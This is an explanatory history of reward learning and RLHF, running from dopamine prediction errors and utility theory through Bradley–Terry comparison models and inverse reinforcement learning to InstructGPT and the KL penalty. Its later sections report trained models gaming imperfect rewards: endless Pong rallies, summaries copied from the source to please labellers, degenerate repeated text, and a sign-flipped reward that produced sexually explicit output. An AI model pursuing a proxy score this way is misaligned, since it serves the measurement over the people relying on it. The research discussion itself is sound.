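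In one simulation, an agent gained fitness only while it was not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different places. A computer searched through many reward functions, and the best ones also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, although this did not itself add to fitness. The extra reward helped because the agent had limited time to learn, whereas a planner with a complete model would have gone for the water without it.

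An evolved reward is a training aid, whereas an engineer's cost is supposed to express what the designer wants. Samuel's fixed term, which measured piece advantage, was closer to an evolved reward, because a player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, and having more pieces only makes that more likely.

### Dopamine

The best-known evidence that animals learn in this way comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the TD error with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

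The TD error follows the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, its arrival before learning gives an error of 1, because nothing predicts it. After learning, the signal has a value of 1, and its unexpected appearance gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice now gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain why the response to the juice disappears, but it treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot produce the burst at the signal.

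Communications of the ACM quotes Barto as saying that these recordings did not exist when the algorithm was designed. The algorithm was therefore not built to fit them, which makes the match more impressive. In 2019 Barto called it "almost universally accepted" that dopamine bursts carry reward prediction errors, but he was more cautious about whether these are TD errors in particular.

Two groups have since challenged even the first part. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured dopamine release in mice and argued that it tracks what the animal has learned about the causes of a reward by looking back at what came before it. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times. The dopamine response grew as the mice got used to this, whereas a prediction error should have stayed the same or shrunk. Luke Coddington and colleagues (2023) found that changing dopamine levels in mice affected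 how fast they learned a behaviour, in ways that did not fit an error in a predicted value. In their model, dopamine sets the step size for adjusting the policy directly, which would make it closer to α in REINFORCE than to the bracketed term in the TD rule.

Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) defended the TD account with an experiment in which mice received extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to a learned signal fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another signal announced them. A TD model predicted this difference once it included a suitable description of the time between trials, while the causal model proposed by Jeong and colleagues did not. The TD model's predictions therefore depend heavily on which states the modeller assumes the mouse distinguishes, and dopamine recordings do not show those states directly.

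## The measurement view: comparisons reveal a scale of value

A prediction error, in a brain or a program, requires a reward to predict. The rules of backgammon supply one, but nobody has such a rule for a kind reply or a good summary. A third tradition, developed in economics, psychology and statistics, starts from the choices people can make without a rule. In this tradition's view, enough choices would let an analyst work out the numerical values that people could never write down themselves.

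John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern compared the problem of measuring value to the early study of heat. People could feel that one body was warmer than another long before anyone could say by how much, but physicists eventually developed a scale of temperature.

### From lottery tickets to utility

In the last chapter of their *Logic* (1662), the French theologians Arnauld and Nicole complain that people look at the size of a benefit or harm and ignore its probability. They imagine ten men who each stake one crown, with the winner taking everything. Each man can win nine crowns or lose one, but losing is nine times as likely, so the game is fair: 1/10 × 9 − 9/10 × 1 = 0. They apply the same reasoning to thunder, which they think deserves very little fear because, by their estimate, lightning kills at most one person in two million.

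Daniel Bernoulli (1738), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, objected that this arithmetic treats a crown as worth the same to everyone. He imagined a very poor man holding a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man wise to buy it at that price. He proposed averaging the utility of the outcomes instead of the money. He assumed that, as a general rule, a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. The ticket's owner should then accept 9,000 ducats if the rest of his fortune is below 40,500.

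Bernoulli also applied the formula to insurance. In his example, a merchant in Petersburg expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. By the formula, the merchant should still buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and an insurer should accept the risk only with a fortune of at least 14,243. The contract can therefore be a good bargain for both.

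His best-known example is a coin game that pays one ducat if heads comes up on the first throw, two if it first comes up on the second, four on the third, and so on. The average payment is infinite, yet no sensible person would give 20 ducats to play. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about four ducats to someone who owns 100 and about six to someone who owns 1,000. Bernoulli credits the mathematician Gabriel Cramer with proposing a similar solution in a letter Cramer wrote in 1728.

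These figures show that the history by Lambert and colleagues is wrong by about two centuries when it dates the "first quantitative application" of such ideas to Frank Ramsey's 1931 essay *Truth and Probability*. Lambert repeats the claim in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his online book. The wording in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* is easier to defend because it credits Ramsey with being the first to quantify preference and belief together.

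Bernoulli had assumed a utility curve and worked out what people should choose. Ramsey, a philosopher at Cambridge, instead inferred utilities from people's choices in his 1926 essay. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* summarises his method, which starts with finding a proposition that the person believes is as likely to be true as false, and whose truth doesn't matter to them in itself. A coin landing heads will usually do. If someone finds run D of the cart exactly as good as a gamble that gives run A on heads and run C on tails, then D lies halfway between A and C in utility. Repeated halving can place any other run on the same scale.

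Once the scale exists, it can measure belief. Suppose a person's utility is minus the cart's cost, so runs A, B and C are worth −160, −200 and −300. If they find run B as good as "run A if it rains tomorrow, run C if it doesn't", their degree of belief in rain must be (300 − 200) / (300 − 160), or 5/7. *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott, 2017) describes Ramsey's theorem as a sketch and somewhat incomplete. The theorem also depends on finding propositions that don't matter in themselves.

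### What the four axioms buy

By the 1940s many economists had given up on measuring utility and worked only with the order of a person's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made utility numerical again in their 1944 book, and the 1947 second edition has an appendix that treats it axiomatically. They took probabilities as given, treating them as long-run frequencies, which made their task simpler than Ramsey's. Lengwiler (2008), in *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory*, remarks that the earliest statements of the theory were the most powerful and that weaker ones followed.

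Their basic test shows which of two preferences is stronger. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the test offers them a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to hold tea or milk. If the person takes the coffee, then coffee is closer in value to tea than to milk for them.

Modern textbooks state the theorem with four axioms about lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each.

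| Axiom | Requirement | A viewer of the cart who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Cannot compare A with B, and isn't indifferent either |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N | Prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Continuity | If L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M | Rejects any chance of C, however small, to get A instead of B |
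| Independence | Mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | Prefers A to B, but prefers B once each comes with an equal chance of C |

If a person's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher average u. The function is fixed except for its zero and its unit, so if u works, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. One construction assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The value of any other outcome is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For a person whose utility is minus the cost, the three runs of the cart have the values 1, 5/7 and 0 on this scale.

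Continuity rules out infinite goods, such as salvation as Arnauld and Nicole describe it. They end their book by arguing that the least chance of salvation is worth more than all the happiness of this world. For someone who agrees, no gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good as a fortune, so no single number can represent the value of salvation.

The theorem assumes that preferences satisfy its axioms and doesn't show that anyone's do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who cannot compare some options. They also state that they have no basis for comparing the utilities of different people. Bellman's recursion needs the utility of a whole run to be a sum of rewards for its steps. The theorem doesn't imply this, because von Neumann and Morgenstern placed all events at a single moment to avoid questions about time. Lambert notes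 that Markov decision processes can in theory be modified to accommodate the theorem, but that researchers rarely do this.

RLHF also uses different data from the theorem. The theorem derives the sizes of preferences from choices among gambles, but people who compare chatbot answers choose between two definite answers. If they always chose consistently, their choices would reveal only an order. The sizes in a reward model come instead from the inconsistency of people's choices.

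### Scores from inconsistent judgements

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published this idea in 1927 as the **law of comparative judgement**. A person comparing two nearly equal weights will sometimes pick the lighter one as heavier. Thurstone supposed that the impression each object makes varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and that the person reports whichever impression is stronger at the time. The closer two objects are, the more often the person reverses their order, so the frequency of reversals measures the distance between them.

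With s for the average impression and σ for its spread, r for the correlation between the two impressions, and Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the law is

P(i beats j) = Φ( (sᵢ − sⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2rσᵢσⱼ) )

In the simplest case, the spreads are equal and the impressions are independent, so the denominator is σ√2. The law can apply even when the impressions don't correspond to a physical quantity. Thurstone also had students judge which of two crimes was more serious.

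Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians, published a model in 1952 that is easier to calculate with. Each option has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same rule in 1929 to rate chess players.) If the strength is the exponential of a score s, the **Bradley–Terry model** reads

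P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

To fit the scores, an analyst looks for those that make the observed choices most probable. If option i beat option j nᵢⱼ times, and the judgements are independent, the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood, is

log L = Σ nᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair.

Suppose a viewer judges each run of the cart by a score of −cost/40, which gives −4 for run A, −5 for run B and −7.5 for run C. The viewer compares each pair 1,000 times, and the win counts match the model's probabilities as closely as whole numbers allow.

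| Pair | True gap | Chance that the first wins | Wins and losses | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.731 | 731, 269 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 2.5 | 0.924 | 924, 76 | 2.50 |
| A and C | 3.5 | 0.971 | 971, 29 | 3.51 |

For a single pair, the likelihood is highest when the model's probability equals the observed frequency, so the gap in scores is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. For A and B, that is ln(731/269) = 1.00. The third row is a test of the model, because the gap between A and C should equal the sum of the other two gaps, and it does, apart from rounding. If A had beaten C only 80 per cent of the time, no three scores would match all three frequencies.

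The scores can also be fitted one comparison at a time. After i beats j, a small gradient step up the log-likelihood raises sᵢ and lowers sⱼ by the same amount, k(1 − p), where p is the probability the model had given to that result and k is the step size. As in the Widrow–Hoff rule, the correction is proportional to the prediction error. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025) point out in *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* that the Elo ratings of chess players are updated the same way. RLHF uses the same likelihood to fit a neural network to comparisons.

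The analyst can even recover the designer's weights from the scores. Suppose the analyst knows that the viewer cares about distance and effort, but not how much, and writes each score as −(w₁ × cost of positions + w₂ × cost of pushes). From the cart's original table, the gap of 1 between A and B gives −20w₁ + 60w₂ = 1, and the gap of 2.5 between B and C gives 200w₁ − 100w₂ = 2.5. The only solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1/40. The viewer weighs distance and effort equally, as the designer did, and the analyst learned this without asking the viewer for a formula. But the analyst had to know to include both distance and effort, because no weight on distance alone fits both gaps.

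Only gaps enter the formula, so, as with the Amazon team's scores, the comparisons say nothing about where zero is. They fix the unit only if the analyst knows how noisy the judge is. With a noise level τ, the model becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ))

and the data determine only the ratio of the gap to τ. Scores of −160, −200 and −300 with τ = 40 predict exactly the same choices as −4, −5 and −7.5 with τ = 1. A judge who never makes a mistake is the extreme case. If A always beats B, a larger gap always fits better, and the estimate runs off to infinity.

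Losing the zero and the unit doesn't affect a search for the best run, since A stays on top. The unit matters when someone subtracts a charge measured in other units, such as the Amazon team's deduction for long answers. It also matters when judges differ. Suppose a second viewer has the same scores but half the noise, and so picks A over B 88.1 per cent of the time, B over C 99.3 per cent and A over C 99.9 per cent. An analyst who assumed the usual noise would find gaps of 2, 5 and 7 and conclude that the second viewer cares twice as much. Pooling equal numbers of judgements from both viewers gives gaps of 1.42, 3.15 and 4.18. The model requires the first two gaps to add up to the third, but they add up to 4.57, so the pooled data don't fit the model even though each viewer's judgements do.

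Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write that standard practice assumes the Bradley–Terry model holds, and that it is unclear what the fitted scores represent when it doesn't. The scores also depend on the choice of curve. Given the frequencies for A against B and B against C, Bradley–Terry makes the second gap 2.5 times the first, while Thurstone's simplest case makes it 2.33 times. Thurstone's case then predicts that A beats C 98.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.1 under Bradley–Terry, a difference that would take more than a thousand comparisons to detect.

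Gambles and noisy comparisons thus give two scales. In the cart example, both place B five sevenths of the way from C to A, but only because the example uses the same number for each. A cautious viewer might refuse any gamble that risked run C and still confuse A and B as often as before. Neither theory determines which scale an optimiser should use.

### From behaviour to objective

An analyst can also watch what people do instead of asking them to compare runs. In 1964, Kalman asked for which cost, if any, a controller that already works is optimal. This problem is now called **inverse optimal control**. Kalman solved it for linear systems with a single control input. Roughly, a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost only if its feedback doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency.

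The cart with unlimited pushes shows how this works. Suppose an operator always pushes it back by the same fraction g of its distance from 0. If the cost is x² + ρu², with ρ as the weight on effort, solving the Bellman equation backwards gives

ρ = (1 − g) / g²

A gain of 0.618 gives ρ = 1, the designer's original weight. An operator who always pushes halfway back must weigh effort twice as heavily as distance. A gain of 1.5 gives a negative weight. The cart still settles at 0, moving from 10 to −5 and then to 2.5, but no cost of this form with positive weights makes that behaviour optimal. We can recover only the ratio of the weights, since doubling both leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

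In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for the same question in Markov decision processes, under the name **inverse reinforcement learning**. Howard's policy iteration stops when no single departure from the policy would bring a higher reward-to-go. Ng and Russell started by applying this condition to an observed policy, which gives a list of inequalities that the unknown rewards must satisfy.

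Too many rewards satisfy these conditions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Less trivial rewards also fit. In the endless cart problem, one could add a bonus of 1 for each unit the cart moves towards 0 and a penalty of 1 for each unit it moves away. From position 10, the extra rewards sum to 10 for every policy that brings the cart to 0, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin and that are small or zero in most states. This gives a definite answer, but the margin is a convention that the behaviour provides no evidence for.

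A perfect operator also reveals less than a noisy judge, because choosing run A every time shows that A is best but not whether B is better than C.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues made use of the noise in 2008. In their method, **maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning**, the analyst measures how much of each feature the operator's runs contain on average, for instance the cost of positions and the cost of pushes. Many sets of probabilities over the possible runs would reproduce those averages. The method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it builds in no further assumptions about the operator. When actions have certain results, this leads to

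P(run) = exp(score of run) / sum of exp(score) over all possible runs

where the score is a weighted sum of the features. The analyst then looks for the weights that make the observed runs most probable.

If A, B and C are the only possible runs, scores of −4, −5 and −7.5 predict that the operator chooses A 71.5 per cent of the time, B 26.3 per cent and C 2.2 per cent. A reward of zero everywhere predicts that the operator chooses each run a third of the time, so a few dozen observations are usually enough to rule it out. The choices still don't determine the zero point, and the unit again depends on an assumption about noise.

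With only A and B available, the formula gives A a 73.1 per cent chance, the same as the Bradley–Terry probability. Asking people to compare runs and watching them choose runs therefore lead to the same equation. Lambert and colleagues find it notable that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, and they attribute this to RLHF having developed through engineering.

The maximum-entropy method can handle random slips, as long as serious ones are rarer than minor ones, but not an operator who makes the same mistake every time. Suppose someone weighs distance and effort equally but believes that each push moves the cart only half as far as it really does. The best policy under that belief pushes the cart back by 78 per cent of its distance at every step. An analyst who assumes that the operator understands the cart would conclude that the weight on effort is 0.36,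 and observing the same operator for longer would only make the analyst more confident.

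## Training a system on human comparisons

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires someone who can already do the task. Few people could steer a robot with a dozen joints, but many could watch two films of it and say in which it did better. From about 2011, several research groups used such judgements to train controllers. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published one such method in 2011 and another in 2012 that also selected which comparisons to request. That year, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier, Weiwei Cheng and Sang-Hyeun Park published a preference-based form of policy iteration, and Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published a method based on comparing pairs of runs.

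According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), Akrour's group worked on small discrete problems and on machines with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Wilson's group assumed that the reward depended on the distance from an unknown ideal policy, and used computer-generated answers in place of human ones. In both cases someone had to know in advance which features mattered, just as the analyst of the cart had to know to include both distance and effort.

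### Clips, scores and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the hand-chosen features with neural networks that read the raw observations. Three processes ran at the same time. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the reward that the networks predicted. A second process showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's runs, and the person chose the better clip, declared a tie or clicked "can't tell". A third adjusted the networks to fit the comparisons collected so far.

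People judged whole clips, but the networks scored single steps. With R₁ and R₂ for the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the predicted choice was

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the score totalled over several steps. It combines a scale inferred from choices with Bellman's assumption that the value of a run is the sum over its steps. The sum has no discount factor, although the algorithm that trained the policy did discount later rewards. The fit also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, so the predicted chance of a choice never exceeded 95 per cent.

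This paper discusses Ng and Russell's method of inverse reinforcement learning in its introduction, though Lambert and colleagues remark that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning. It explains that demonstrations are unsuitable for a robot whose body is very unlike a person's.

The first tests used tasks that already had a written reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only for grading. On eight simulated robots, 700 human comparisons per task usually gave results close to those of reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the true reward. People had favoured clips in which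 the car made any progress towards passing another, which is a form of shaping. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

People's comparisons can also miss what a video doesn't show. In the robot tasks, the original written rewards included a penalty for large torques (turning forces), much like the penalty for hard pushes in the cart's cost function. Christiano and colleagues removed it because a viewer can't see torque. Similarly, someone who watches silent films of the cart sees where it goes but not how hard the motor works, so no number of comparisons would recover the weight on effort.

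The method was meant to train behaviour for which nobody had a reward. The researchers themselves made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, which taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. It took 800 comparisons to teach another robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic instead of passing it.

The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the networks captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to odd behaviour. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

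### From robots to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, which was trained to predict the next token (often a word or part of one). Labellers read the start of a passage and picked the best of four continuations. An earlier version had asked for ratings from one to ten, but good labellers used the scale in different ways, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

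For each of two style tasks, 5,000 such choices were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88 per cent of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86 per cent when it was vivid description.

Training the model to summarise took 60,000 labels, and the results looked even better at first. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But the model was mostly copying, and took 71 per cent of its sentences on Reddit and 98 per cent on news whole from the source. A program that took the first three sentences of each text did better still. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and it is also easy for a hurried labeller to check. The scale had recovered the labellers' choices well enough, but Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged something other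 than the quality the researchers had in mind.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore spent much of their effort on the labellers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent out comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check. Labellers came to agree with the researchers 77 per cent of the time. From 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, like Adaline's gains) learned to write summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the gain came from length, because the trained models also wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a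 larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65 per cent of the time.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from a single task to whatever requests OpenAI's customers submitted, and produced InstructGPT. The training data included example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors also ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from these rankings. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 received worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

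The judges in these tests were largely the same contractors who had supplied the training data, but a separate group gave similar results. The training contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. If they all shared one scale and every pair of answers were equally close, each would need to pick the better answer about 84 per cent of the time to agree that often (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). Reward models trained on comparisons from four fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 per cent of the time. A reward model therefore matched a new contractor's choices nearly as often as another contractor did. Ouyang and colleagues state that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers, and not "human values" in general.

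### The four steps and where they came from

InstructGPT first learned to imitate the contractors' written answers, which were desired outputs in Adaline's sense. The four steps of RLHF itself came after this imitation stage.

The first step is to sample several answers to each prompt. The answers vary because the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. This step comes from the psychology of learning. A randomly initialised network would almost never write a readable sentence to reward, just as Skinner's pigeon never took the first swipe at the ball. Training the network by imitation first makes it produce answers worth selecting from.

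People then compare the answers. This step comes from psychological measurement, where Thurstone had his students compare crimes. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

The third step fits the reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each pair, the loss (the number that training makes smaller) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's choice:

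loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = ln(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If they score the same, it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 1 lower, it is 1.31. Reducing the loss raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The formula comes from the measurement of choice. Training reduces the loss in many small steps proportional to an error, the method Widrow and Hoff used.

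Lambert and colleagues print the loss with its sign reversed, as log(1 + exp(r_chosen − r_rejected)). A model trained to reduce this loss would learn to give rejected answers the higher scores. Ziegler and colleagues make a similar mistake, omitting the minus sign in front of the logarithm. Their results show that their code didn't follow the printed equation. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both print the loss correctly.

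Because comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. A positive score then means that the reward model scored an answer higher than a typical contractor's answer. Unlike the cart's zero, this one is a convention rather than a target.

The last step optimises the policy. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. All three groups who worked on text used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor–critic method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. The actor's update makes answers that do better than expected more probable, an idea that comes from the Law of Effect by way of REINFORCE. The critic's use of forecasts comes from the work of Samuel and Bellman. In InstructGPT the critic started as a copy of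 the reward model. Because each answer gets a single score at the end, the critic has much less to forecast than in checkers or in the robot tasks of 2017, where every step had its own predicted reward.

### A charge for changing

If PPO raised the reward model's score and nothing else, the text would soon stop making sense. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a program that scores how positive a text is, and one continuation began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent it, they subtracted a charge from the score of each answer:

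total reward = r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ρ(y))

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the policy in training gives it, and ρ(y) is its probability under the reference policy, usually the model as it was before this step. The number β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that is ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy gets a penalty of 2.3β. Averaged over the answers the policy produces, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The penalty is therefore known as the **KL penalty**.

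This is the clearest case of RLHF taking a method from control theory. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022), a survey, traces control with a KL penalty to Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that in Todorov's version, the controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. Without a penalty, it would always jump to the best state. The penalty is the KL divergence between its chosen probabilities and the "passive dynamics", which is how the system would behave if left alone. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives the example of a pole balanced on a cart, where any departure from the system's unaided motion requires energy.

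The first cart's effort cost can also be written as a KL divergence. Suppose random jolts move the cart at each step and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of ½. A push of u shifts the curve by u. The KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted curves is u² / (2 × ½) = u², which is the cost of effort in the original problem.

Control theorists also liked this charge partly because, as with squared errors, they could solve the resulting equations. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) reports that several groups independently found a restricted class of problems in which the Bellman equation becomes linear and has an exact solution. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) restated Todorov's problems as the minimisation of a KL divergence, so that people could find a controller by calculating with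 probabilities.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to sequence generation. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) cites Todorov and Kappen and describes KL control as a branch of stochastic optimal control. It replaces the passive dynamics with a network already trained to imitate existing sequences. In its music experiments, the rewards came from music theory. Ziegler and colleagues cite this work for their own penalty.

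The purpose of the KL penalty changed over time. For Todorov, it represented the effort of control. In *Sequence Tutor*, it preserved what a network had learned from data. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for using it, including variety and coherent text. They also wanted to keep the policy among answers for which the reward model's scores were still valid, a concern that doesn't arise when the cost function is specified explicitly.

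### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the average total reward has a simple form:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β ln Z

Put this into the total reward. The terms with ρ(y) cancel, and the average over the policy's answers becomes

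β ln Z − β × average of ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which can't be negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the total is highest when π = π*.

Suppose the cart's three runs are the only possible answers, with equal reference probabilities and the scores −4, −5 and −7.5 from the earlier example.

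| β | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.715 | 0.263 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 |

As β decreases, the policy moves from choosing each run about a third of the time toward always choosing run A. With β = 1, the probabilities match those from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The policy then picks A over B in the same proportion as the viewer did, 73 to 27, so it reproduces the viewer's inconsistency as well as the viewer's preferences. With a smaller β, it picks A over B more often than the viewer did.

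The unit of the scores now matters, because only r/β enters the formula. The analyst inferred score gaps of 2, 5 and 7 from the second viewer of the cart, who had the same tastes as the first but made fewer mistakes. At β = 1, those scores give the last row of the table instead of the middle one. A judge who makes fewer mistakes therefore has the same effect on the policy as a smaller β, even if the judge's underlying preferences haven't changed.

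The reference policy can matter more than the scores. If it had given run A a probability of 0.01, run B 0.49 and run C 0.50, the best policy with β = 1 would pick A only 5 per cent of the time and B 88 per cent. If it had given A a probability of zero, the best policy would never pick A, whatever its score.

For text, nobody can compute Z, because the number of possible answers is far too large, so PPO only approaches this policy. Even with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a clear gap between their trained models and an estimate of the optimum, though longer training closed most of it. (Direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses the same formula to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

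Choosing β in advance was awkward because training runs with the same β ended up at different distances from the reference. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the KL divergence and let a feedback rule adjust β. The rule raised β by up to 2 per cent when the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2 per cent when the divergence was below. This is ordinary reference-following control, like a car's cruise control. The target for the cheerful continuations was 10, which means a typical answer became about 22,000 times as probable as before, or a factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

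### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a night when their model trained towards low scores because a code change had reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language.

The researchers instructed labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful. But the model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

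In effect, the optimiser had treated a reward as a cost. Changing the sign of r in the formula for the best policy gives ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β) / Z. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the cart's policy would then choose run C 89.9 per cent of the time and run A 2.7 per cent. Costs and rewards are mathematically equivalent, as the textbooks say, but the conversion must be made exactly once wherever it is needed.

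Such a mistake is easier to notice in the cart's cost than in a reward model's scores. If the cost kept rising, an engineer would see it moving away from its target of zero. A reward model's scores have no such target, so the number alone doesn't show whether high or low is good. A person who read the output would have noticed the mistake at once. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labellers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

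### Training in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories have since replaced much of the human judgement with machine judgement. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook describes a general shift from human to synthetic data. In AI feedback, a language model, rather than a human labeller, compares the answers. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which the model compares answers using a list of written principles. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same, but the fitted scores now estimate which answers another model would choose.

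A **rubric** tells the judging model what to look for in the answer to one particular prompt. A rubric for the cart might give three points if the cart ends at 0 and two points if no push exceeds 8. Run A would earn two points, run B three and run C two. The rubric's writer chooses these weights, as a control engineer does, and could rank A above B by swapping them. For text, though, the criteria are phrases such as "explains the risk clearly", and a language model still has to decide whether an answer meets them.

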